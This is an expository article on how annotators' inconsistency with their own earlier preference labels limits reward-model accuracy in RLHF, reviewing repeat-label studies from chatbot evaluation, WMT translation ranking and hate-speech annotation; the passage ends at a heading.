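# Annotator self-inconsistency and the limit it sets on learning from human preference labels

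## What a preference label is and why it can change

A preference label records a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better than the other. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these labels from people called annotators. They do this because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick one. When annotators see a pair they have already judged, they often pick the other response. Researchers call this self-inconsistency, or low intra-annotator agreement.

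Developers train a model to predict preference labels, then grade it by how often its predictions match labels that were not used in training. An annotator who would have answered differently on another day therefore adds error to both the training and the grading, so even a perfect model would score below 100%. Whether this shortfall can be reduced depends on what causes the answers to change.

### Collecting the labels

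In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. Annotators rank a language model's responses. If several people judged the same response, the developers combine their judgements, for instance by majority. They use the results to build a reward model, a second model that scores responses. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the labels themselves, so errors in the labels affect it too.

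Some comparisons are easy. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of two responses to a prompt asking why the sky is blue. One explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones, and the other mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". Real pairs can be much closer. In the course textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reproduces two ChatGPT answers so alike in content that he uses them to show how noisy preference data can be.

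Annotators usually answer on a graded scale, such as a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points, which leaves no middle option, so the annotator has to favor one response. The scale records preference strength, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce each answer to a binary label before they train the reward model. An annotator who moves from 4 to 5 on the eight-point scale therefore reverses the label, even though a larger move from 1 to 4 would leave it unchanged.

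*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two chatbot answers to their own past queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks, from 87 participants, 148 were "about the same". On a scale without a middle option, participants would have had to record a preference in those 148 cases.

### Training and grading a reward model

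Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns scores into probabilities. Write a for the score of response A and b for the score of response B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives it about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The model assumes that odds multiply. If people choose A over B at 3 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1, the model implies that they choose A over C at 6 to 1. Human preferences need not follow this rule, and Lambert calls the model a useful approximation rather than a law of nature.

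For each labelled pair, training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the response that the annotator chose. If the model scored that response 2 points higher than the other, the penalty is about 0.13. Had the annotator picked the other response, the same scores would give a penalty of about 2.13, and training would push them hard in the opposite direction. Over many labels, these pushes balance. If 75% of the labels on a pair favour A, the penalty is lowest when A's score leads by about 1.1, the gap at which the formula gives 75%. A well-trained reward model therefore estimates how often people choose A, and this estimate is only as meaningful as the frequency it represents.

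To grade the model, developers set aside some labelled pairs and never train on them. The model gets a pair right if it scores the annotator's chosen response higher, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its model on people whose labels were not used in training, kept only the 291 pairs with a clear preference, and reported 72.8% accuracy. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 68.0% of the time.

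The model matched strangers' labels more often than people matched their own earlier labels. This is partly because the two figures come from different sets of pairs. The rest of the explanation depends on what the probability in the formula refers to.

### One person's wavering or a divided population

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone started from the observation that people give different answers on different occasions when they compare the same two weights, shades of grey or handwriting samples. He supposed that each look at a specimen produces a slightly different impression of its quality. These impressions form a bell curve around a typical value, and the observer prefers whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. Reversals are frequent when the two typical values are close together, or when a specimen is hard to judge consistently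 and so has a wide curve.

On this reading, the choice probability, p, is the chance that a single annotator picks response A from a given pair on a new occasion. The Bradley-Terry model has the same structure but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data almost equally well.

Thurstone then extended his law to a group in which each person judges each pair once. The probability is now the share of the population that picks a given item, which is the average of p over everyone in it. He thought this extension was fairly safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting. He also required that the group not be "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of a specimen. Annotators of chatbot responses may well be split in that way.

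Suppose 75% of the labels on a pair of responses favour A over B. Two different pools of annotators could have produced that figure. In a wavering pool, each person picks A 75% of the time. In a divided pool, 75% of the people always pick A and the rest always pick B. With one label per person, nobody can tell the pools apart, and a reward model trained on either ends up with the same scores.

Asking each annotator the same question again distinguishes a pool of wavering annotators from a divided pool. If the two answers are independent, a wavering annotator repeats the first answer with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, while a member of the divided pool always repeats it. Comparing answers from different people cannot distinguish the pools, because two people agree 62.5% of the time in both. Actual pools are presumably mixtures of the two.

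The same arithmetic explains the odd result in the memory study. In the wavering pool, a predictor that always answers "A" matches 75% of labels, while the annotators match their own earlier labels only 62.5% of the time. The predictor matches more often because its answer never changes, whereas both of an annotator's answers can vary.

### Three sources of variation

The first reason a label can change is that the same person changes their answer. Lambert's *Lecture 8* compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different leading chatbot. One rhymes cheerfully, while the other dwells on a curved bowl and three seconds of memory. A reader could easily pick the first on Monday and the second on Thursday without any change in what they want from a poem. Lambert also notes that preferences can drift during and after labelling. A lasting drift is different from a random choice,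 but repeating the question once cannot distinguish them.

People can also hold different standards from one another, even if each person's standard is stable. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. One answer includes information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, and another uses the space for something else. Most of the customers come from richer families and prefer the second answer, but the poorer students prefer the first and would say so every time they were asked.

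Other influences push all annotators in the same direction. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France. One response says "Paris", and another adds how long the city has been the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. If annotators tend to reward length for its own sake, they will favour the longer response even where the developer wanted the short one. They will make the same choice if asked again, and other annotators will agree with them. A shared bias like this raises every measure of agreement, so high agreement does not show that labels are right. Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases of preference data, along with prefix bias, where the opening of a response influences the choice too much.

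Position bias works differently from length bias. If annotators favour whichever response appears on the left, their measured consistency rises when a repeat test keeps the order and falls when it swaps the sides. A reward model can learn to treat length as quality because length is present in the text, and this improves its accuracy on held-out labels. But the model's input doesn't usually include which side a response was on, so if the developers randomise the sides, position bias acts as noise in the labels.

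Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the label but is not available to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week (if it affects people's choices), and momentary noise in one person's judgement. In their formal treatment, the choice is fixed once the hidden context is fixed, and the probability that A wins is the share of contexts in which A comes out ahead, with ties counting half. The reward model therefore cannot distinguish a wavering individual from a divided population.

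They also prove that standard training handles it by learning scores that rank responses by Borda count, the average probability of beating the other available responses. The scores don't reflect how strongly anyone feels. In the college example, many rich students with a weak preference therefore outweigh a few poor students for whom the information decides whether they can afford to go.

### Measuring agreement

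Self-agreement, C, is the share of repeated items on which an annotator gives the same label both times. The flip rate, D, is one minus C. Between-annotator agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. All three are raw percentages, not corrected for matches that would occur by chance.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic in annotation work, tries to take the chance matches out:

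kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept their overall habits but chose without regard to the item. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two annotators judge 100 pairs of responses, each with a longer and a shorter response.

| | Annotator 2 picks longer | Annotator 2 picks shorter | Total |
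|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks longer | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Annotator 1 picks shorter | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The two annotators both pick the longer response in 65 of 100 pairs and both pick the shorter in 10, so their raw agreement is 75%. But one picks the longer response 80% of the time and the other 75%. If they chose independently at those rates, they would both pick the longer response in 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of pairs and both pick the shorter in 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, which makes chance agreement 65%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.29. The same calculation works for one annotator who labels the same pairs in two sessions.

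For preference labels, kappa depends on how the researchers name the categories. Suppose they record each choice in the same 100 pairs as "left" or "right", with the longer response on the left in half the pairs of every cell. Each annotator now picks left half the time, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.50, even though no answer has changed. A kappa for preference data therefore means little unless the researchers report how they named the categories, and they should report the raw percentage with it.

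Whether developers should check for agreement between annotators depends on why they asked them. Coyne distinguishes annotators who stand in for the designers' judgement, annotators who supply evidence about some fact, and annotators who have authority to decide because they represent the public. Disagreement is a warning sign in the first two cases, but it is expected when annotators represent a population with varied views, and forcing them to agree would falsify the result. Coyne's argument concerns disagreement between people. It does less to excuse one person who reverses their own judgement, because a representative whose vote would change on another day is an unreliable guide to what anyone wants.

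### Irreducible relative to what?

In statistics, irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible predictor given a fixed set of inputs, so it can change when the inputs change. In the divided pool, a reward model can match at most 75% of the labels if its inputs don't identify the annotator. If the developers add the annotator's identity and the model has learned that person's standards, it can match all the labels. In the wavering pool, adding the annotator's identity doesn't help, and only information about whatever swayed the person that day would improve the predictions.

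The limit also depends on how annotators are asked for their preferences. Lambert remarks that researchers have not studied well how subtle changes in an interface affect its users. A "same" button removes some forced guesses, and dropping the close calls removes more. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones, and the researchers tested their model only on the strong ones. A limit calculated for that subset would not apply to everything that people ask a chatbot.

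Last, the accuracy a predictor can reach depends on the scoring target, which is what the developers check its predictions against. If an annotator picks A three times out of four, a predictor that always answers "A" will match a single fresh label 75% of the time. It will match the majority of three fresh labels about 84% of the time, since at least two of the three will usually be A, and it will always match the annotator's most frequent answer. The highest expected accuracy any predictor can reach against a given target is the accuracy ceiling, and the gap between the ceiling and 100% is the noise floor. On a test made up of such pairs, a reward model could score 80% against single fresh labels only through luck or leaked test data, because the ceiling is 75%. A model that scored 80% against the annotator's most frequent answers would still be getting one pair in five wrong.

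## Tests that show people the same model responses twice

Preference datasets rarely include two answers from the same person to the same question. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the most widely used ones lack the repeated items needed to measure self-consistency, so the direct evidence comes from a few small studies. Some repeat a choice between two responses. Others repeat a rating or reword the item, and their results can't be converted into a flip rate.

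### Repeated choices

In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants saw the same queries and stored responses, but not their earlier choices. The researchers counted a repeat as consistent if the participant preferred the same response both times, even if the strength of the preference changed.

| First answer | Same side on the repeat | Self-agreement | Approximate 95% interval |
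|---|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60% to 85% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41% to 75% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57% to 78% |

These intervals treat the 75 repeats as independent, but they came from only ten people, some of whom are probably more consistent than others. If differences between people account for a tenth of the variation in whether a repeat matches, the 75 repeats carry about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the overall interval widens to roughly 54% to 80%. The test also can't show whether everyone is slightly inconsistent or a few people are very inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator to estimate one person's consistency, and this study averaged 7.5.

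The gap between strong and slight preferences is also uncertain. It is 15 points in the sample, with a 95% interval from about -7 to 37 points. One would expect strong preferences to be steadier, but this test is too small to establish that they are.

The five-point scale also let participants answer "about the same". None of the 75 first answers was a tie, since 46 were strong preferences and 29 were slight. If a participant answered "about the same" on the repeat, the researchers' definition implies that this counts as a change, because the participant did not prefer the same response both times. The 24 changes may therefore include both reversals and ties, and the published table doesn't separate them.

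This could make a large difference. In the main study, people chose "about the same" in 18% of judgements. If they did so equally often on the repeats, 13 or 14 of the 24 changes would be from picking a side to choosing "about the same". People who picked a side both times would then have picked the same side about 83% of the time. Any accuracy ceiling calculated from this test depends on which of the two figures is used.

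Some participants may have had good reasons to change their minds. The queries came from their own chat histories and often concerned short-term needs. One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next afternoon. Three days later, someone might well weigh two suggested schedules differently. The test can't distinguish this kind of change from random inconsistency.

The researchers also ranked each participant's 100 candidate pairs, giving priority to large differences that came from the stored memories, and kept the top 15. Ordinary datasets include many pairs that are much more alike, so self-agreement on them could be lower.

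The researchers describe their reward model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their strong preferences. This comparison is fairer than one with the overall rate of 68.0%, because the 72.8% and 73.9% both concern "much better" answers. But a model's accuracy can exceed people's self-agreement, as the example of the wavering pool showed. The 73.9% also comes from only 46 answers, too few to tell whether the model is close to human consistency.

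On the quarter of pairs where the model was most confident, its accuracy rose to 88.8%. People's choices were presumably also more consistent on those pairs. If so, the average self-agreement combines pairs that people judge almost the same way every time with pairs where they are close to guessing.

*Video2World* (2026) includes an even smaller test of repeated comparisons. Three raters compared interactive worlds that AI coding agents had built from videos, and could also call the two candidates equivalent or both poor. After the researchers matched up the candidates' identities, the answers were consistent on 8 of 12 repeats, or 67%. This is close to the 68.0% above, but the interval runs from about 39% to 86%, so the similarity may be due to chance.

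### Repeated ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for people who had scored similar items more than once. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The analysis uses these scores rather than choices between two responses.

A person's ratings can change without changing which response they prefer. Suppose someone gives response A a score of 80 and response B a score of 60, then a week later gives them 60 and 40. Both ratings have fallen by 20 points, but the person still prefers A. If the scores had started at 71 and 70, a two-point change in one of them could have reversed the preference.

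To find similar prompts, the researchers used an embedding model, which converts each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. They paired prompts rated by the same annotator if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

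The threshold partly determines these rates. The researchers chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's scores. If those differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation however consistent the annotators are, so a rate of 35.7% is roughly what the threshold alone would produce. The size of the standard deviation is more informative, and 15 points is a fairly large typical shift on a 100-point scale.

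The PRISM figure has a more serious problem, because the researchers matched prompts but not responses. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, the annotator had scored two different responses to the same prompt. People are supposed to give different scores to different responses, so about half of the 136 pairs are not evidence of inconsistency.

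A robustness check in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The researchers varied the similarity threshold from 0.60 to 1.00, and the share of inconsistent PRISM pairs stayed between 54% and 55%. If matching prompts identified items that deserved the same score, the share should have fallen as the prompts became more alike. At the 0.9 threshold, the check included 43,933 pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent. These figures are hard to reconcile with the main analysis, in which 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent. The paper's claim that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs seems to come from the larger set.

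#### The 44 identical repeats

The researchers then kept only the cases where the model, prompt and response were all the same, which left 44. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello". Another gave 89 and then 15 to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache, a container that hobbyists hide for others to find.

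These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The sample includes only cases where the two scores differed by at least 15 points, so it excludes, for example, an identical response scored 70 and then 72. Calculating a rate would require counting all the identical repeats, including the consistent ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their design rules out such an estimate.

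They sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers people give without holding an opinion. They attributed another 14 to preferences that the annotator constructed on the spot. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or as evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and the last looked like a real but unsettled view.

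The researchers classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They present this as evidence that their categories capture something real. But they classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content, so the result follows largely from their method.

They also did not require the rest of the conversation to match. A reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice" might deserve a different score depending on the advice. The differing scores in some of the 44 cases could therefore be reasonable, although a friendly greeting seems unlikely to deserve 10 points out of 100 in any conversation.

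#### Steadier ratings

People can be much more consistent when asked a different question. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how similar pairs of chatbot responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the left and right responses swapped. In a second round a day later, the annotators rated similarity of meaning and form separately.

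| Rating | Exact repeats | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 points |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 points |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 points |

The overall figure of 16 out of 24 (67%) is almost the same as the 68.0% in the memory study, but the two percentages measure different things. The 67% counts only exact repeats on a five-point scale, which is a demanding standard, and none of the similarity ratings moved by more than one point. In the memory study, a participant who started at "much better" could move one point, to "slightly better", and still count as consistent. The 12 of 46 participants whose answers failed this test must have moved by at least two points.

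This suggests that people judge similarity more consistently than preference, but the studies aren't directly comparable. Qiu and colleagues repeated items within a session, so some annotators may have remembered their earlier answers, while the memory study repeated them after three days. None of the 24 repeats showed a large change, but with so few repeats, the true rate of large changes could still be as high as about 12%. The annotators were also told to ignore which response was better, so none of these ratings records that.

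The same study also shows that people can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. Two annotators' overall ratings of the same pair were within one point of each other 78% of the time, while every annotator stayed within one point of their own earlier rating. These annotators resemble the divided pool described earlier more than the wavering one.

Ratings have been less stable over longer gaps and in other media. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated a set of images again after six months. The weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.54. The researchers call this moderate agreement, and most of the changes were between neighbouring scores. A result from one person is little evidence of how consistent other annotators would be,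 and this annotator's standards could have changed over the six months.

Studies of agreement between different raters can't replace repeat tests. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) measured how reliably people rate responses in audio and in text, and found that moderate reliability requires averaging three or four raters. This helps in planning a dataset, but it doesn't separate each rater's inconsistency from stable differences in taste between raters.

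### Reworded prompts

The PluriHarms annotators never rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead compared each annotator's ratings of similar prompts, and the 673 observations come from only seven pairs. The researchers judged that three pairs were the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one of those four, both prompts were requests for stories about children tormenting a cat, but the second specified more graphic detail.

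The 35.7% inconsistency rate covers all seven pairs, including the four where a careful annotator should give different scores. By the criteria in the paper's appendix, in 106 of the 240 observations counted as inconsistent, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. Out of 281 observations, 29.2% differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. Even so, the rate varied widely between pairs:

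| Equivalent pair | Average ratings | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The Goldman Sachs questions are almost harmless, so most ratings sit near zero and have little room to move. Agreement on them therefore reflects the limits of the scale more than the consistency of the annotators. In the reactor pair, the average rating fell by 15 points from one wording to the other, and one annotator rated one version 100 and the other 0. Random wavering would push ratings up as often as down, so much of the difference in averages must come from something that moved many annotators in the same direction, probably the wording.

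A single researcher judged the two wordings in each of the seven pairs to be equivalent. An annotator who answers the two reactor prompts differently because one seems to describe a more dangerous action is not being inconsistent. To measure self-agreement, the researchers would also have needed to repeat each wording exactly. They could then have subtracted the changes that occur without any rewording.

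#### Inconsistency and harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent annotators rate prompts as less harmful. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards permissive judgements as well as adding random noise.

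This measure of inconsistency compares an annotator's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, rather than ratings of repeated or closely matched prompts. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, with the help of three language models. For each annotator, they calculated how much the ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings varied about as much within a theme as across the whole dataset.

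A high ratio could come from careless rating or from careful distinctions between requests. Suppose a theme contains five requests of varying seriousness. A strict annotator might rate all five near 100, while a more permissive one spreads them from 20 to 90. The second annotator gets a higher inconsistency ratio and a lower average harm rating, even if each would give the same ratings a second time. We might therefore expect the correlation from differences in strictness alone.

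This also affects the paper's claim that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and labeled the prompt by whether most of them gave a harm rating above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the labels of 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

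Some flips would occur with any selection of annotators, because five people can easily split either way on a borderline prompt. A useful comparison would be the number of flips after removing a random half of the annotators. The simulation shows that the choice of annotators matters when there are only a few per prompt, but not that the remaining annotators' labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

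### Carelessness or lack of opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues give two arguments against a simpler explanation for all these results, that people weren't paying attention. First, inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and answer consistently on unambiguous items. Second, inconsistencies depend on the wording of the prompt and the type of content, which wouldn't happen if people were answering at random. If inattention were the explanation, developers could fix most of the problem with clearer instructions and better screening.

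The first reply would be strong if the researchers reported a separate inconsistency rate for the attentive annotators, but they don't. The second rules out only the crudest form of inattention. Annotators may still skim greetings and routine answers out of boredom and read controversial ones carefully. We would expect scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting from an annotator with no opinion, but also from one who barely read it.

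Some of the 44 cases do look like carelessness. In two of them, the chatbot had repeated the user's message. One annotator scored this failure 47 on one occasion and 1 on another, and the researchers suggest that the annotator hadn't read the response the first time.

They also tested whether annotators' characteristics predict inconsistency. Demographic, political and psychological variables explained almost none of it, so a developer couldn't use people's profiles to screen out inconsistent annotators. But these variables don't measure how attentive someone was on the day. The analysis also used the same within-theme ratio as the harm results.

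A better way to separate the two explanations is to mix repeated items with items that have a known answer. *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* (2025) did this with comparisons of wireframe models of buildings and other structures. Annotators, many of them professional 3D modellers, picked the model that better matched a reference. The researchers repeated some pairs, occasionally in reverse order, and added others in which they had deliberately damaged one model.

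The annotators were right on 98.3% of the easy planted pairs. Annotators this accurate are clearly paying attention, so if they change their answers on harder pairs, it is more likely because the pairs are close. A preference study could plant similar pairs by pairing a good response with an obviously broken one, such as a reply that only repeats the question.

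## Repeat labels in translation ranking and text classification

More than a decade before ChatGPT, machine translation researchers were asking people to judge the same outputs twice. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) has held an annual contest between translation systems since 2006, and its organisers rank the entries mainly by human judgement. They repeat some items to check how reliable those judgements are.

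### Repeated comparisons at WMT

*Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) reports on the 2008 contest, in which judges ranked up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each judge saw 10% of the items twice, so the organisers could measure self-agreement. Another 40% came from a pool that all the judges shared, which let the organisers also compare judges with one another.

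The organisers then broke each ranking into pairs. A ranking of five translations gives ten comparisons, and in each one the first translation is better, the second is better, or they tie. The results matched 69.1% of the time when the same judge compared the same two translations twice, and 57.8% of the time when two different judges compared them.

Translation ranking is the closest precedent for preference labels, because judges compare several machine outputs for one source text and decide which are better. In *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2014) explain that splitting a ranking into pairs discards how far apart the ranks were, much as developers discard preference strength when they reduce a graded answer to a binary label. One of the models they tested for scoring the systems resembles Thurstone's but allows for ties.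 Its single noise term covers both the subjectivity of the task and differences between judges, so this model can't separate one judge's inconsistency from disagreement among judges either.

Translation judges had an advantage over most chatbot annotators because they could check the outputs against a human translation, but they had to rank up to five outputs at once. If a judge moves one translation on the second attempt, up to four comparisons can change together, so the 69.1% comes from fewer independent judgements than there are comparisons.

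### Results by year

The 2010 kappas below come from *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011). The kappas for 2011 to 2014 are averages over language pairs from the 2014 findings.

| Contest | Self-agreement (kappa) | Between-annotator agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.537 | 0.367 |
| 2010 | 0.633 | 0.487 |
| 2010, without human translations | 0.601 | 0.439 |
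| 2011 | 0.583 | 0.395 |
| 2012 | 0.407 | 0.330 |
| 2013 | 0.479 | 0.260 |
| 2014 | 0.522 | 0.367 |

Judges agreed with themselves more than with each other in every contest. The changes from year to year are harder to interpret because the languages, systems and judges also changed. For German-to-English translation alone, the self-agreement kappa went from 0.576 in 2011 to 0.392, 0.535 and then 0.344. In 2013, about two thirds of the judgements came from paid online workers, who were less consistent than the researchers. *WMT10 Shared Tasks* (Koehn, 2010) also found a large gap, with a self-agreement kappa of 0.309 for a group that appears to be paid workers and 0.633 for experts.

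Some comparisons were also very easy. In 2010, the organisers hid human translations among the machine outputs to catch people who clicked at random. Judges ranked the human translation at least as high as its rival 96% of the time, so including these comparisons raised both kappas. According to the 2014 findings, the 2011 figures are probably inflated for the same reason.

The formula for chance agreement also changed. In 2008 and 2010, the organisers assumed that the three results were equally likely, which puts chance agreement at one third. The later figures use how often judges recorded ties. When Bojar and colleagues applied a similar method to the 2010 data, the self-agreement kappa fell only from 0.633 to 0.609. They note that the choice matters more for individual judges. A judge who calls almost everything a tie will be very consistent, but won't tell the organisers much about which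 system is better.

Ties also prevent us from calculating a flip rate from these figures. The 2010 kappa of 0.601, which excludes the human translations, corresponds to raw self-agreement of about 73%, so about 27% of the results changed. Ties made up about 17% of all comparisons. If ties never changed, judges who picked a side both times would have picked the same side about 68% of the time. If half the ties became a preference on the other occasion, that figure would have been about 87%.

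### Shorter texts and simpler questions

The 2008 judges also ranked translations of short phrases within sentences and said whether each translation was acceptable.

| Task | Self-agreement | Between-annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rank whole sentences | 69.1% | 57.8% |
| Rank phrases | 82.5% | 67.1% |
| Accept or reject phrases | 92.8% | 82.1% |

Judges were 13 points more consistent when they ranked phrases than when they ranked whole sentences. This may be because a phrase of up to 15 words has fewer qualities to weigh against each other, whereas one translation of a sentence may be more accurate and another more fluent. Agreement between judges followed a similar pattern in the 2010 data. Once Bojar and colleagues removed the human translations, agreement was reasonably high only for sentences of up to about 10 words, and the median sentence had 20. Chatbot responses are often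 much longer, so we might expect people to be less consistent when judging them, although these responses also differ from translations in many other ways.

The yes-or-no question looks even easier, partly because it has two possible answers instead of three and partly because the organisers left out every "not sure". Those made up 5% to 12.5% of the answers, depending on the task, and were probably the cases where judges would have wavered most.

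WMT previously asked judges to score fluency and adequacy on five-point scales. The organisers dropped this in 2008 because it was slow and unreliable. Two judges gave the same sentence the same score less than 40% of the time. Comparing outputs was an improvement, but judges still changed almost a third of their answers when they repeated a comparison.

### Memory and the gap between labels

Researchers in other areas of language processing rarely measure self-agreement. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported it, more than half of them about machine translation. That is very few, even though many of the other papers would have had no use for it.

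Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough information to work out how long the annotators waited between labels. Most of the others repeated items within the same session, when annotators may simply remember what they answered. Suppose that an annotator recalls and repeats the earlier answer on a share m of the items, and judges the rest afresh with self-agreement C. The measured figure is then

measured self-agreement = m + (1 − m) × C

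If C is 74% and the annotator remembers 30% of the items, the test will give about 82%. Figures from a single session are therefore better read as upper limits.

*Consistency is Key* summarises two studies of how the time between repeat labels affects consistency. Li and colleagues (2010) had annotators match words in a sentence to words in its translation, then repeat the task after one week, two weeks or a month. Consistency fell steadily as the gap grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had annotators repeat ratings on a scale after a few minutes to a few days, and also found more inconsistency after longer gaps.

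Fading memory would produce this pattern, but so would a gradual change in the annotators' standards. Measuring how noisy a label was when it was collected requires a gap long enough for annotators to forget their answers but short enough that their standards haven't changed. Some tasks may have no such gap. The three-day gap in the chatbot memory study, which found 68.0% self-agreement, could have been too short for some participants and too long for others.

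In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), annotators returned after two to eight weeks, and those who came back later were no less consistent. The researchers suggest that a two-week gap may be enough, but they had few data points, and in the word-matching study consistency was still falling after a month.

### Labelling hate speech twice

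Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran asked native German speakers fluent in English to label 96 short texts, half in English and half in German, as hateful or not hateful. In the second round, half of the texts appeared in the same language as before and half in the other. The researchers analysed the labels from the 22 people who completed both rounds and passed every attention check.

| Measure | Raw agreement | Kappa |
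|---|---|---|
| Same person, all repeats | 74.5% | 0.49 |
| Same person, same language | 72.3% | 0.44 |
| Same person, other language | 76.9% | 0.53 |
| Two different people | 64.2% | 0.29 |
| Majority label, round one and round two | 88.4% | 0.77 |

People were more consistent when the language changed. The researchers had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggests that offensive words feel weaker in a second language, but they doubt that 96 texts are enough to isolate an effect of language. The 72.3% figure is more relevant for comparison with preference labels because it comes from repeats of exactly the same text.

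Individual annotators repeated between 20.0% and 91.6% of their own labels. Because the 22 annotators varied so much, the average of 74.5% is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction. The annotator with the lowest score changed about 77 of 96 labels, whereas tossing a coin would change only about half. This person may have called nearly everything hateful in one round and almost nothing in the other. They could still have passed the attention checks, which were all clear examples of hate speech. Without this annotator, the average would be about 77%.

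#### The majority label

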